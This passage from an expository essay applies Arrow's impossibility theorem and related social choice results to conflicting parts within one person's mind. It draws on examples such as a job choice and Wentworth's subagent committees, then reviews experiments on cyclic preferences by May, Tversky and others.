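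A person can also keep independence and give up the overall ordering. In *Greek To Me*, Vienneau (2009) imagines someone who judges three cars by aspects such as fuel efficiency and roominess, which rank the cars in Condorcet's pattern. He chooses between any two cars by taking the one that more aspects favour, but is willing to take any car when offered all three. No aspect is a dictator, since each loses on some menu, and no car beats another on every aspect, so the Pareto condition rules nothing out. Vienneau thinks independence is trivially satisfied too, which is correct as long as there is only one profile. However, the choices are not menu consistent. The person takes only A when offered A and B, but would be as willing to take B as A if C were also on offer.

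In *Intradimensional single-peakedness and the multidimensional Arrow problem*, Christian List gives a reason why it may be acceptable for one aspect to dominate. He considers groups whose members rank policies separately on several dimensions, such as economic growth, employment and ecological sustainability. A member is a dictator if the group prefers x to y whenever that member prefers x to y on every dimension. A dimension is dominant if the group prefers x to y whenever every member prefers x to y on that dimension. A group can avoid a dictator by putting the dimensions in a fixed order, voting on the first and using each later one only to break ties. The first dimension is then dominant, but List thinks this can be defensible if the members agree on which dimensions matter most.

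Groups often disagree about priorities at least as much as about the options themselves. List's theorem assumes two or more people, but one person can use a similar defence, since she needs nobody else's agreement to put pay first. She may be unsure of her priorities, though, or think that no concern should always come first. List mentions that a group can sometimes avoid the problem by deciding each dimension separately. The woman can't do this, because each job comes with its own pay, work and hours.

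The economist David Kelsey suggested another way out in 1986. He argued that a person with several objectives may be unable to form a transitive ordering and so may have to satisfice, Herbert Simon's term for settling on an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. Whether she has to do so depends on the information she has, and in social choice theory an important part of that information is how far different preferences can be compared. The woman could set a minimum for pay, interest and free time and accept the first job that meets all three. None of her wishes would then be a dictator, but if several jobs were good enough, her choice would depend on the order in which she considered them.

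### When all the parts agree

If every voter prefers x to y, a society that chooses y disappoints everyone. The Pareto condition, which rules this out, seems just as reasonable for a mind. If all the woman's wishes favour job A over job B, it is hard to see what could count in favour of B.

This argument assumes that the list of parts includes everything that matters to the person. The polite guest's appetite and his liking for icing may both favour the large slice, but he takes the medium one. If those are his only parts, he violates the Pareto condition. Adding politeness as a third part would explain his choice, but politeness lacks the fixed ranking that Arrow's theorem requires, because it counts against the medium slice only when no larger one is on the plate. Politeness could rank the slices if we treated "a medium slice beside a larger one" and "a medium slice as the largest" as different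 options, but then we could no longer test whether he chooses consistently between the same options on different menus.

Agreement between the parts is also less convincing if their beliefs contradict one another. Suppose employer A may expand, which would bring promotions and long hours, or shrink, which would bring neither. Job B offers modest prospects and moderate hours either way. One subagent cares about the woman's career and expects the firm to expand, so it favours A. Another cares about her free time and expects the firm to shrink, so it also favours A. If the woman thinks the two outcomes are equally likely, she may sensibly prefer B. Criteria such as salary don't raise this problem, because they have no beliefs.

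The Pareto condition can also conflict with a division of responsibility among the parts. Sen proved in 1970 that it can conflict with individual liberty, even if only two people each have the final say over one pair of options. Rizvi (2001), in *Preference Formation and the Axioms of Choice*, treats how one person forms preferences as a version of this conflict and concludes that the resulting preferences will not generally satisfy the usual axioms of choice.

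For example, suppose a woman lets her Catholic identity decide whether she works on Sundays and her identity as a lawyer decide which field of law she practises. She has three offers, which her identities rank as follows:

| Identity | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholic | Tax law, free Sundays | Tax law, Sunday work | Criminal law, free Sundays |
| Lawyer | Tax law, Sunday work | Criminal law, free Sundays | Tax law, free Sundays |

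The two tax law jobs differ only in Sunday work, so her Catholic identity decides between them, and she prefers the one with free Sundays. The two jobs with free Sundays differ only in field, so her identity as a lawyer decides, and she prefers criminal law. Both identities rank tax law with Sunday work above criminal law with free Sundays, so under the Pareto condition she does too, and her preferences form a cycle.

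This argument does not use Arrow's independence condition, so giving up that condition would not help her. The conflict arises because each identity's ranking depends more on the matter assigned to the other than on its own. She could keep the division of responsibility and abandon the Pareto condition, but she would then choose criminal law with free Sundays, although both identities prefer tax law with Sunday work. Abandoning the division would be easier, because Sen's version protects people's control over their private lives, and an identity has no private life to protect.

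### Whether the theorem is surprising within a person

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some theorists, following William Riker, take Arrow's theorem to show that democracy, in the sense of government by the will of the people, is an incoherent illusion. Leibo and colleagues think the theorem is much less shocking when applied within one person. Their theory explains behaviour mainly by social influences, such as repeated encouragement or disapproval, each of which ranks the possible actions. They model the brain on a large language model, which either selects one influence to control behaviour or mixes several. They combine these influences into one person's preference, whereas Arrow combined the preferences of many people into a social one.

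They argue that everyone knows people do not always act rationally, so it is no surprise if a person fails to meet all of Arrow's conditions. They see the theorem mostly as a constraint that makes their model fit familiar features of human thought, such as framing effects, in which the way options are described changes what a person chooses.

This is a good reason not to be alarmed, but it does not mean that the theorem explains people's irrationality. Leibo and colleagues hold that individuals often violate independence and can also have cyclic preferences, but the theorem requires only that some condition fail. A person who uses Borda's method violates independence but never has a cycle, while a person who uses majority rule satisfies independence but can have cycles. The theorem also does not predict framing effects, because an aggregation rule gives the same result however anyone describes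 the options.

Leibo and colleagues illustrate cycles with a choice between a beach holiday, a mountain-climbing trip and a cultural trip to a foreign city. A person's health-conscious identity prefers the beach to the mountains, her adventurous identity prefers the mountains to the city, and her intellectual identity prefers the city to the beach. If each identity decides its own comparison, her preferences form a cycle.

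The example doesn't specify where each identity ranks the remaining holiday. Suppose that the full rankings are these:

| Identity | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-conscious | Beach | City | Mountains |
| Adventurous | Mountains | City | Beach |
| Intellectual | City | Beach | Mountains |

Under majority rule, the city beats both of the other holidays and the beach beats the mountains, so there is no cycle. If we exclude ties, there are 27 ways to complete the three rankings, because each identity could put the remaining holiday first, second or third. Majority rule produces a cycle in only three of them, and one of those cycles runs in the opposite direction.

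The cycle in the example therefore comes from switching between identities, not from combining their full rankings. According to Leibo and colleagues, the available options usually prime a person to decide by one particular influence. If a given pair of holidays always primes the same identity, the person has an aggregation rule. This rule meets Arrow's independence condition, because her preference between the beach and the mountains depends only on how her health-conscious identity ranks those two. It also meets the Pareto condition and has no dictator, but it does not always give an ordering. If the advertisement she has just seen determines which identity decides instead, no aggregation rule describes her, and Arrow's theorem does not apply.

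Someone whose preferences cycle because she switches between identities may be able to end the cycle by considering what all three identities favour before she compares any two holidays. With the rankings in the table, majority rule among her identities would select the city. This would not help if her identities' full rankings formed Condorcet's pattern.

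## Whether a mind needs a complete ranking in order to act

Arrow required the overall preference to be an ordering, but the woman with three job offers only has to take one of them. If she can find a job that no other job beats, it may not matter whether or how she ranks the rest.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arrow defended the requirement of an ordering in 1963 by appealing to rationality and also by arguing that an ordering makes the final choice independent of the path that leads to it. Charles Plott developed this second idea in 1973. Someone with many options can divide them into small groups, pick the best from each group, and then choose among the picks. Her choice is path independent if the result is the same however she divides them. She fails this test if she follows majority rule and it gives a cycle, but she can pass it without an ordering. She only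 needs to compare every pair and have transitive strict preferences, even if her indifference is not transitive. For example, she may be indifferent between commutes of 20 and 22 minutes, and between 22 and 24, but prefer 20 minutes to 24.

### Oligarchies

Sen showed in 1969 that this weaker requirement is compatible with all of Arrow's other conditions. In the same year, Gibbard showed that every rule that meets this requirement and those conditions makes some set of parts an oligarchy. The woman prefers x to y whenever all its members do. Each member also has a veto, because if even one member prefers x to y, she does not prefer y to x.

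*Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings* (Weymark 1984) gives a short proof. The Pareto condition makes the set of all parts decisive, so if there are finitely many parts, there is a smallest decisive set. Suppose it consists of money and curiosity, and suppose money has no veto, so that the woman prefers B to A because curiosity ranks B higher, although money ranks A higher. By independence, she still prefers B to A if her wishes change only where they rank C. Let money rank the jobs in the order A, C, B, let curiosity rank them B, A, C, and let free time rank C above B. Money and curiosity both rank A above C, so she prefers A to C. She also prefers B to A, so she prefers B to C. But only curiosity ranks B above C, so by the spreading step of Arrow's proof it is decisive alone. This contradicts the assumption that the smallest decisive set has two members, so money must have a veto.

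An oligarchy with only one member is a dictator. If money and curiosity form the oligarchy, the woman's original wishes make her prefer B to C, because both members rank B above C, and leave A tied with each of the others, so she can take A or B. Free time has no influence unless money or curiosity ranks two jobs equally. If the rule treats all three wishes alike, they all belong to the oligarchy and all three jobs tie, so spreading power more widely makes her less decisive.

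The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as an unpromising way to make decisions for a society. An oligarchy among the parts of one person wrongs nobody, but it may give her little guidance.

### When only cycles are ruled out

An even weaker requirement is that the woman's strict preferences never form a cycle. She could then prefer A to B and B to C while being indifferent between A and C. There would still always be at least one job such that she prefers no other job to it.

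Vetoes return even here if the rule meets some further conditions. Holliday and Pacuit (2020), in *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*, discuss a theorem by Julian Blau and Rajat Deb, which says that some part has a veto over every pair of options if all of the following hold:

- The domain is unrestricted, and the overall preference never contains a cycle.
- The rule meets Arrow's independence condition.
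- The rule is neutral, so that exchanging two options in every part's ranking also exchanges them in the result.
- The rule is monotonic. If the person prefers x to y, she still does so after x rises in some part's ranking and everything else stays the same.
- There are at least as many options as parts.

Three jobs and three wishes are enough to show that some wish must have a veto if the comparisons are to avoid a cycle. If no wish had a veto, each wish could lose a comparison to the other two. By monotonicity, neutrality and independence, any two wishes that agreed would then prevail over the third on every pair of jobs. Condorcet's profile would therefore produce a cycle, as it does under majority rule.

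With more parts than options, the veto may belong to a group. Suppose the woman has five wishes and prefers one job to another only if at least four of them do. Any two wishes together can then veto a preference, though no single wish can. With three jobs, this rule never produces a cycle. A cycle would consist of three preferences, each lacking the support of at most one wish, so at least two wishes would support all three. That is impossible, because each wish's own ranking has no cycles. With five jobs, the same rule can produce a cycle.

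The doctor who lies about soup but not about a grave diagnosis would reject neutrality, and without neutrality a rule can limit vetoes to particular comparisons. For example, the woman could follow any two of her three wishes when comparing A with B or B with C, but prefer A to C, or C to A, only when all three agree. This rule never produces a cycle, and a single wish can block a preference only between A and C.

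Holliday and Pacuit relax independence instead. Their preferred rule, Split Cycle, starts with the majority preferences and discards the smallest majorities in each cycle. Suppose two of five wishes rank the jobs ABC, two rank them BCA, and one ranks them CAB. B beats C by four to one, while A beats B and C beats A by only three to two. Split Cycle discards the two smaller majorities, so only C is defeated and the woman can take A or B. With her original three wishes, all the majorities are the same size, so the rule discards them all and no job defeats another.

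### What a veto would be in a mind

The veto in these theorems blocks a preference but not necessarily an action. If curiosity vetoes a preference for A over B, the woman may be indifferent between them, toss a coin, and take A.

Some psychological theories describe parts of the mind that block actions. In *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*, Sotala discusses "protectors", subagents that try to keep a person out of situations that once had terrible consequences. His example is Eric, who learned as a child that disagreeing with people was unsafe. As an adult he agrees to too many requests, because a protector still stops him from saying no, even though another part of him may see that refusing would be better.

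However, Sotala also describes decisions as a competition in which systems in the brain send bids for or against an action, and protectors' bids have especially large weights. Enough opposing bids could still outweigh a protector's, so a large weight is not a veto. If Eric would refuse a request that threatened his job, his protector has no veto in Gibbard's sense, because a veto would hold however strongly his other parts favoured refusing.

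### Gaps instead of ties

Ties that result from vetoes can cost a person money. When money and curiosity form the oligarchy, the woman prefers job B to job C and is indifferent between A and each of the others. If she has B, she might swap it for A and then swap A for C, since she is indifferent each time. She would then pay to swap C for B, leaving her with the job she started with and less money.

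Suzumura consistency, named after the economist Kotaro Suzumura, forbids any cycle of preferences and ties that contains at least one strict preference. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, argues that rationality requires this much consistency but does not require a person to compare every pair of options.

Weymark proved a counterpart to Gibbard's theorem that allows her overall preference to leave some pairs of options unranked. The parts, unlike Binder's identities, still have complete orderings. Where the overall preference does rank options, both its strict preferences and its ties must be transitive. There is again an oligarchy of parts with vetoes, but when two of them have opposite preferences over a pair, the pair is now unranked instead of tied.

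With finitely many options, at least one is always undominated, meaning that the person prefers no other option to it. If no part ranks two options as tied, a given oligarchy leaves the same options undominated under both theorems. Here they are still A and B, but the woman's lack of preference between two jobs no longer means she is willing to swap one for the other.

Allowing gaps in a ranking is not always enough to avoid a dictator. *Aggregating partially ordered preferences* shows that Arrow's result extends to incomplete rankings under certain conditions, even if the aim is only to find the most preferred options.

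### The unanimity committee

In *Why Subagents?*, the AI researcher John Wentworth describes a system that stays as it is when its ranking doesn't compare its current state with an alternative. Its parts form a committee that makes a change only when no member objects.

His example is someone who prefers any topping to plain cheese pizza, and prefers pepperoni and mushrooms together to either alone. If this person has a pepperoni pizza or a mushroom pizza, he won't swap it for the other. He isn't indifferent between the two, because an indifferent person would swap back and forth for free. His behaviour can be explained by a committee of two, in which one member cares only about pepperoni and the other only about mushrooms.

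| Pizza | Pepperoni member | Mushroom member |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Adding a topping lowers neither member's score, so the committee agrees to it. Replacing pepperoni with mushroom lowers the first member's score, and switching back lowers the second's, so one member objects to each change.

Wentworth claims that such a committee can represent any consistent preferences, even incomplete ones. By "consistent" he means that they contain no cycle. He also assumes that someone who prefers x to y and y to z prefers x to z. His argument uses the order dimension of a person's preferences, which is the smallest number of complete rankings that agree on exactly those preferences.

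Such rankings always exist. If someone has no preference between x and y, we can extend his preferences to a complete ranking with x above y, and to another with y above x. A committee with a member for each of these rankings, for every unranked pair, agrees on all his preferences and disagrees about everything else. Often fewer members are enough. The pizza example has dimension two, because every preference in it holds in both of these rankings, which disagree only about pepperoni and mushroom:

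1. Both, pepperoni, mushroom, cheese.
2. Both, mushroom, pepperoni, cheese.

The woman's original wishes conflict over every pair of jobs, so as a committee they would refuse every swap. A committee of two, with the rankings ABC and CBA, would do the same. An observer looking for the smallest committee that fits her behaviour would therefore find two parts, although she has three wishes.

The model also covers preferences that depend on the past. Wentworth imagines someone who prefers New York to Boston after arriving from Washington, but Boston to New York after arriving from Philadelphia. These preferences become consistent if we treat "New York after Washington" and "New York after Philadelphia" as different options. Since people's behaviour often depends on what came before, he suggests that it usually resembles a committee's choices.

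Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved a similar theorem about gambles in 2004. Standard expected utility theory assumes that people can compare any two gambles. Dubra and his colleagues dropped that axiom but kept the others, including independence, which is unrelated to Arrow's condition. Under this axiom, a preference between two gambles stays the same if each is mixed in the same proportion with a third. They showed that a set of utility functions then represents a person's preferences. She finds one gamble at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as much expected utility.

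Each function acts like a committee member. Wentworth's argument does not cover uncertainty, and he called extending it to uncertain, path-dependent choices a wide-open problem. The 2004 theorem had already given an answer for gambles with known probabilities and preferences that do not depend on the past.

However, gambles do not resolve the woman's conflict. Each job ranks first according to one of her wishes, so exchanging it for any gamble that might give her another job would be worse according to that wish.

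### Gains that a committee passes up

Wentworth later changed his mind about whether these committees are stable, and he credits an argument by someone he calls Nate. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell argue that members who can veto changes often do better by giving up some of their vetoes.

They imagine two people, John and David, who share a pizza and occasionally get the chance to exchange it. John likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy. David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni, so they cannot get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy. They could agree to give up these vetoes.

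This could be a bad deal for David if there are many more chances to exchange anchovy for pepperoni than mushroom for anchovy. Wentworth and Lorell therefore randomize whether each promise takes effect. With the right probabilities, David and his partner can expect to have anchovy as often as before, but pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, which both prefer.

The argument applies whenever someone prefers one option to another but has no preference between a third option and either of them. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that such preferences are unstable, because the committee's members have an incentive to fill in the missing preferences until a single utility function describes the whole committee.

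The woman's three original jobs do not fit this pattern, because her wishes do not agree about any of them. But suppose she already has job D, the worst-paid job in the four-job example. All three wishes rank B above D, and only curiosity ranks D above A. Suppose also that employer B hires only people who have worked for employer A. Curiosity vetoes the move from D to A, and money and free time would veto the move from A to B. She therefore stays in job D, although moving to A and then to B would satisfy all three wishes better.

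The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied in a comment on *Why Not Subagents?* that planning can prevent the loss without filling any gaps in the ranking. Under his Caprice Rule, a person rejects a sequence of moves if another available sequence is at least as good by all her utility functions and better by at least one. She may choose any of the remaining sequences. If the woman knows that A leads to B, she will not stay in D under this rule. She can take A and then move to B, and she still has no preference between A and B or between A and D.

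Wentworth answered that people often don't know which opportunities will come later. Thornley responded that the woman can treat the first step as a gamble. If she thinks there is an even chance that B will make her an offer, she can compare staying in D with an equal chance of A or B. She should take the gamble if it satisfies all her wishes better than staying does. If it satisfies some better and others worse, staying is not clearly a mistake. If it never occurs to her that A might lead to B, the missed opportunity gives her no reason to change her preferences.

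A contract between her wishes would need similar forecasts, since its probabilities depend on how often each offer comes. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that members with different beliefs might not find a contract they all like. They also note that the members in their model look ahead when they make the contract but not when they vote on trades. A designer or evolution might set up shortsighted parts in this way, but a woman who can plan for her wishes doesn't need them to bargain.

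In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Petersen developed the reply mathematically. He proved that an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid plans that are worse by its own standards if it looks ahead and follows a suitable rule, even under uncertainty. In the discussion of the article, a critic objected that such a rule merely fills the gaps in the agent's preferences at the start.

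Petersen's example of a hungry and thirsty mule suggests that a mind can act without a complete ranking. The mule cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, so it picks one arbitrarily, say the hay, and walks towards it. An observer can now predict where it will go, but this does not show that it prefers hay to water, because it could just as well have gone to the water.

### Choosing with the conflict unresolved

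In *Conflict and Social Agency* (1982), Isaac Levi argued that a rational agent can choose without settling which option is best overall. He rejected, for both persons and groups, the assumption made by Arrow and most theorists of rational choice that an agent must resolve conflicts between values before choosing, or that the choice itself expresses a resolution. Levi counted anything as an agent if it has beliefs, values and choices that we can properly judge by standards of rationality, and he saw no reason for those standards to be stricter for groups than for persons.

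He illustrated his view with a problem from the economist Maurice Allais. A man first chooses between these two options:

- A certain $1 million.
- A gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing.

He then chooses between two others:

- An 11% chance of $1 million.
- A 10% chance of $5 million.

Allais reported that prudent people most often take the certain million in the first case and the chance of $5 million in the second. Someone who maximises expected utility cannot strictly prefer both of these options. In both cases, they should take the first option if going from nothing to $1 million is worth more than ten times as much to them as going from $1 million to $5 million, and the second option if it is worth less than ten times as much.

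Levi suggested that the man may have no settled view about this ratio. Expected utility then doesn't settle his choice, and he can turn to a secondary criterion, such as the worst possible outcome. In the first case, he takes the certain million. In the second, the worst outcome is nothing either way, so he compares the next worst and takes the chance of $5 million. He has then made both common choices without preferring either option all things considered.

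The same can be true of moral conflicts. In an example from Jean-Paul Sartre, a young man must choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. Levi held that the young man can join without believing that this was the better choice, and that the conflict can remain after he has decided.

On this view, Arrow's theorem arises because Arrow demands an overall ranking while his other conditions, which forbid both comparisons of strength and a dictator, rule out every way of reaching one. Levi would drop the demand for a ranking when there is no good reason to favour any particular resolution. He could accept leaving some conflicts unresolved, but he still found the theorem troubling because under Arrow's conditions no conflict could ever be resolved. He was not convinced that comparisons between people are always out of place.

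A unanimity committee and Levi's approach give the woman different advice about her job offers. The committee's advice depends on her present situation. If she already has job B, she keeps it. If she is unemployed, her wish for free time may veto every offer. If any job would satisfy all her wishes better than unemployment does, she takes the first job she can get and then refuses to change. The committee meets all of Arrow's conditions except the requirement of an ordering, but her choice may depend on which employer calls first.

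Levi's approach lets her choose on other grounds. Suppose she takes job A because that employer is the least likely to go bankrupt. She need not think that A is best, and she does not have to wait for time pressure to force a decision, as the vacillating person described by Steedman and Krause does. Security could be seen as a fourth wish, but here it counts only when the other three fail to agree.

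A secondary criterion can make her choices cycle, though. Suppose D is the most secure job, followed by A and then B. Her wishes conflict over D and A, so she takes D for its security. They also conflict over A and B, so she takes A for the same reason. But she takes B over D, because B satisfies all three wishes better. If she paid a little for each change without looking ahead, she could go from A to D to B and back to A and end up poorer. Thornley's rule would prevent this, since staying in A would leave her with more money and satisfy her other wishes no less. Her preferences contain no cycle, because she prefers B to D and has no preference within the other two pairs. But an observer who took every choice as a sign of preference would conclude that her preferences are cyclic.

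## What people's choices show about internal conflict

If a person settled every choice between two options by a majority of her wishes, her choices would form a cycle whenever those wishes ranked the options in Condorcet's pattern. Researchers have looked for such cycles since the 1950s and have found some, but it is hard to tell whether a cycle comes from conflict among parts, changing tastes or mistakes.

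### May's marriage partners

May thought that only observation could show whether people's preferences contain cycles. As Nurmi explains in *Institution Design and the Preference Ranking Assumption*, May took a preference for A over B to mean that a person is more likely to choose A when offered those two options in a given experiment. Under this definition, someone who prefers A to B and B to C need not prefer A to C, because that is a separate choice.

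May asked 62 college students to choose between three hypothetical marriage partners. Bar-Hillel and Margalit (1988), in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*, give the descriptions:

| Partner | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Very intelligent | Plain | Well off |
| B | Intelligent | Very good-looking | Poor |
| C | Fairly intelligent | Good-looking | Rich |

The partners rank ABC by intelligence, BCA by looks and CAB by wealth, the same pattern as the woman's job offers under her three wishes. Seventeen students chose in a cycle, and all of them preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, as majority rule predicts. May concluded that they had followed the majority of the criteria.

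The direction of the cycles is better evidence than their number. If all 62 students had tossed a coin for each comparison, about 15 would have produced a cycle, but only about half of those cycles would have run in the predicted direction. The chance that 17 random cycles would all run that way is about one in 131,000.

However, the students could have produced these cycles without counting how many criteria favoured each option. Suppose each student decided each comparison by whichever criterion came to mind first, and each of the three was equally likely to come first. Two of the three criteria favour A over B, so a student would choose A with a probability of 2/3, and the same holds for B over C and C over A. Each student would then produce the predicted cycle with a probability of 8/27 and the opposite one with a probability of 1/27. Among 62 students, that makes about 18 predicted cycles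 and two opposite ones, which is close to the 17 and none that May found.

Neither equal voting among the criteria nor random choice of a criterion explains the whole group's rankings. A student who gave each of the three criteria one vote would have had a cycle, but 45 students did not. Of these, 21 ranked the partners by intelligence, when we would expect about nine to do so if students chose a criterion at random. Bar-Hillel and Margalit suggest that the 45 either treated one criterion as overriding or weighed the advantages against one another. They add that people are more likely to make such trade-offs once they notice that they are in a cycle, so some of the 45 may have avoided one deliberately.

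The 21 students who ranked by intelligence may not have had a dictator in Arrow's sense, since some might have accepted a slightly less intelligent partner who was far richer.

### Tversky's gambles

A cycle can also arise from a rule that counts no votes. Suppose the woman prefers the job that pays more, unless the difference is $10,000 or less, in which case she prefers the one with the shorter commute. Job C has the shortest commute and job A the longest. A pays $10,000 more than B, and B pays $10,000 more than C, so she prefers B to A and C to B because of the commute. But A pays $20,000 more than C, so she prefers A to C.

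Amos Tversky designed five gambles to bring out this kind of rule. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, gave each gamble one prize and a chance of winning it:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Participants saw each gamble's prize as a number but its chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, so they could easily overlook a small difference in chances. Tversky expected some of them to choose the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles in the list, but the better chance of winning when comparing the first gamble, a, with the last, e.

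He first invited 18 Harvard undergraduates to a preliminary session and kept only the eight who showed signs of this pattern. Over the next five weeks, each made every comparison 20 times. Six had cycles in their majority choices. The first participant, for example, chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose e over a 85% of the time. Another said in an interview that he took the higher prize when the gambles were close and the higher probability when they were far apart. The participants were nevertheless almost certain that their preferences were transitive.

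Tversky then tested 36 other students in a single session. Thirteen showed the pattern with the original gambles. When he doubled the gaps between the chances of winning, which made them harder to ignore, only six did. When he kept the original chances and narrowed the gaps between the prizes, eight did.

Tversky wanted to know whether people could reliably produce cycles, so he selected eight participants for their tendency to do so. His main experiment therefore does not show how common cycles are.

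These cycles also differ from Condorcet's. In every pair of gambles, the one with the better chance of winning has the smaller prize, so a majority vote between these two criteria would always tie. A part of the mind that cares about the chance of winning but treats small differences as ties ranks a and b equally, and likewise each later pair of neighbours, but ranks e above a. Arrow requires each voter's ties to be transitive, so this part cannot be one of his voters.

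### Tastes that change between choices

Tversky counted a person as preferring one gamble to another if they chose it more than half the time. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) shows how this can mislead, using the example of a student who offers his advisor two of three meeting places. She always picks the nearer one. On Mondays she teaches beside the alumni center (A), on Wednesdays beside the library (B), and on Fridays near the coffee shop (C). From nearest to farthest, the places are ABC on Mondays, BCA on Wednesdays and CAB on Fridays.

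Suppose a woman has a clear ranking of A, B and C every day, but the ranking differs between weekdays. Over many meetings, a student sees her choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time, and he suspects that her preferences are cyclic. The cycle appears only when he pools her choices, because he is in effect taking a majority vote across her daily rankings.

A ranking without a cycle can contain at most two of the three preferences "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". So however often someone switches between such rankings, their percentages for these three choices can add up to at most 200%. The advisor's add up to exactly 200%. The woman's would add up to 300% if she always followed the majority of her three wishes and never made a mistake.

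Tversky's first participant chose a over c 70% of the time, c over e 60%, and e over a 85%. These add up to 215%, above the 200% limit, but with only 20 choices per pair, the excess could easily be due to chance. Regenwetter and colleagues tested all such limits together for each of the eight participants. Six exceeded at least one limit, but only one by a statistically significant amount.

Two earlier reanalyses of the same data had disagreed. In 1985 Iverson and Falmagne applied a corrected version of Tversky's test and found only one significant violation. Myung and colleagues supported Tversky's conclusion in 2005, but according to Regenwetter and colleagues, they did not consider that each person might have switched between transitive rankings.

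Regenwetter and colleagues also repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students. Each student made 818 choices, which covered an updated version of Tversky's gambles, a second set with cash prizes, and a third with prizes such as film rentals and coffee. Only two of the 54 data sets significantly exceeded the limits, and both came from the same student. Chance alone could produce two or three in that many tests. The test was fairly sensitive, since it detected about 77% of violations in a simulation of 1,000 different alternatives.

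Their results make cycles look rarer, but they don't rule out conflict within a person. The weekdays in the advisor example could be replaced by moods. If the woman's wish for money decided on some days, her curiosity on others and her wish for free time on the rest, her choices would look like the advisor's. Her parts would then take turns deciding, like identities that respond to whatever she has just seen, and Arrow's theorem would not apply.

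Someone whose choices stay within the limits may still have cyclic preferences. Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, imagines a group in which one-third have a cycle, one-third have the opposite cycle, and one-third have a transitive ranking. If the last third ranks the options ABC, two-thirds of the whole group choose A over B, two-thirds B over C, and two-thirds A over C. The pooled choices look transitive, although two-thirds of the group have cyclic preferences. The same could be true of one person whose preferences change.

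### Gambles designed to produce cycles

Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, looked for cycles with gambles modelled on a mathematical paradox. In one of their 11 sets, each gamble had three equally likely prizes:

- X paid £15, £15 or £3.
- Y paid £10 in every case.
- Z paid £27, £5 or £5.

Gamble X has a two-thirds chance of paying more than gamble Y, Y has a two-thirds chance of paying more than gamble Z, and Z has a five-ninths chance of paying more than X. Someone who always chose the gamble more likely to pay more would therefore choose in a cycle, taking X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X.

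Butler and Blavatskyy describe such a case as a *voting paradox with a single voter*. Of 27 equally likely combinations of prizes, X pays more than Y in 18, Y pays more than Z in 18, and Z pays more than X in 15. Majority voting can produce a cycle of the same form, but the "votes" here belong to possible outcomes, not to parts of a mind.

One hundred students at the University of Warwick made each choice twice, with other tasks in between, and later played one of their chosen gambles for real money. Excluding a control set, about 26% of their choices from each trio of gambles formed a cycle, but for X, Y and Z the figure was 59%. Most of the cycles ran in the opposite direction to the one that inspired the design, so most of these participants were not simply choosing the gamble more likely to pay more.

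The figure of 59% is hard to explain by some kinds of randomness. In *On the Likelihood of Cyclic Comparisons* (2011), Rubinstein and Segal consider someone who compares two options by drawing one possible outcome of each and choosing the option with the better draw. They prove that such a person's choices form a cycle at most 8/27 of the time, or about 30%.

Changing tastes do not fully explain the result either. Participants chose Y over X 71.5% of the time, Z over Y 64.5%, and X over Z 73%, a total of 209%. Any one ranking of the three options can agree with at most two of those choices, so the total could not exceed 200% if every choice followed a ranking, even if the rankings varied between days or between people.

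Participants also ranked all three gambles at once. They ranked Y first 48.5% of the time, although they chose Y over Z only 35.5% of the time when those were the only options. Anyone who ranks Y first also ranks Y above Z, so a mixture of fixed transitive rankings could not produce these figures. But as with the attraction effect, adding a third option might have changed how people compared the other two.

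Birnbaum used the repeated choices to separate preferences from mistakes. He assumed that each participant had the same preferences in both rounds but sometimes chose wrongly, with a separate error rate for each question. For X, Y and Z, 26 participants had the same cycle both times (Y over X, Z over Y and X over Z), and nobody had the opposite cycle both times. He estimated that 51% of participants really had this cyclic preference, but his model fitted these choices rather badly, so the estimate is less secure than the repeated cycles. He found convincing evidence for cycles in only two other sets, with estimates of 34% and 38%.

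In his reply, *Intransitive preferences or choice errors?* (2020), Butler maintained that these results generally supported the original findings. Birnbaum and Diecidue had found very few repeated cycles in a 2015 study of other gambles. Some people therefore seem to have cyclic preferences that are not just mistakes, but mainly with particular combinations of options.

Two rounds of choices reveal little about any one person. For *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (2021), Birnbaum presented each choice 60 times over 30 sessions to estimate each participant's preferences and error rates separately. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) also examines how to distinguish cyclic preferences from noise. Decision times can help, because people tend to decide more slowly when they find two options almost equally good. A cycle of quick and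 frequent choices is therefore harder to dismiss as indecision.

### Why a cycle does not prove that there are parts

Suppose the woman reliably prefers job A to B, B to C and C to A, and takes A when offered all three. Her three wishes could produce this cycle by majority rule, but so could many other sets of parts.

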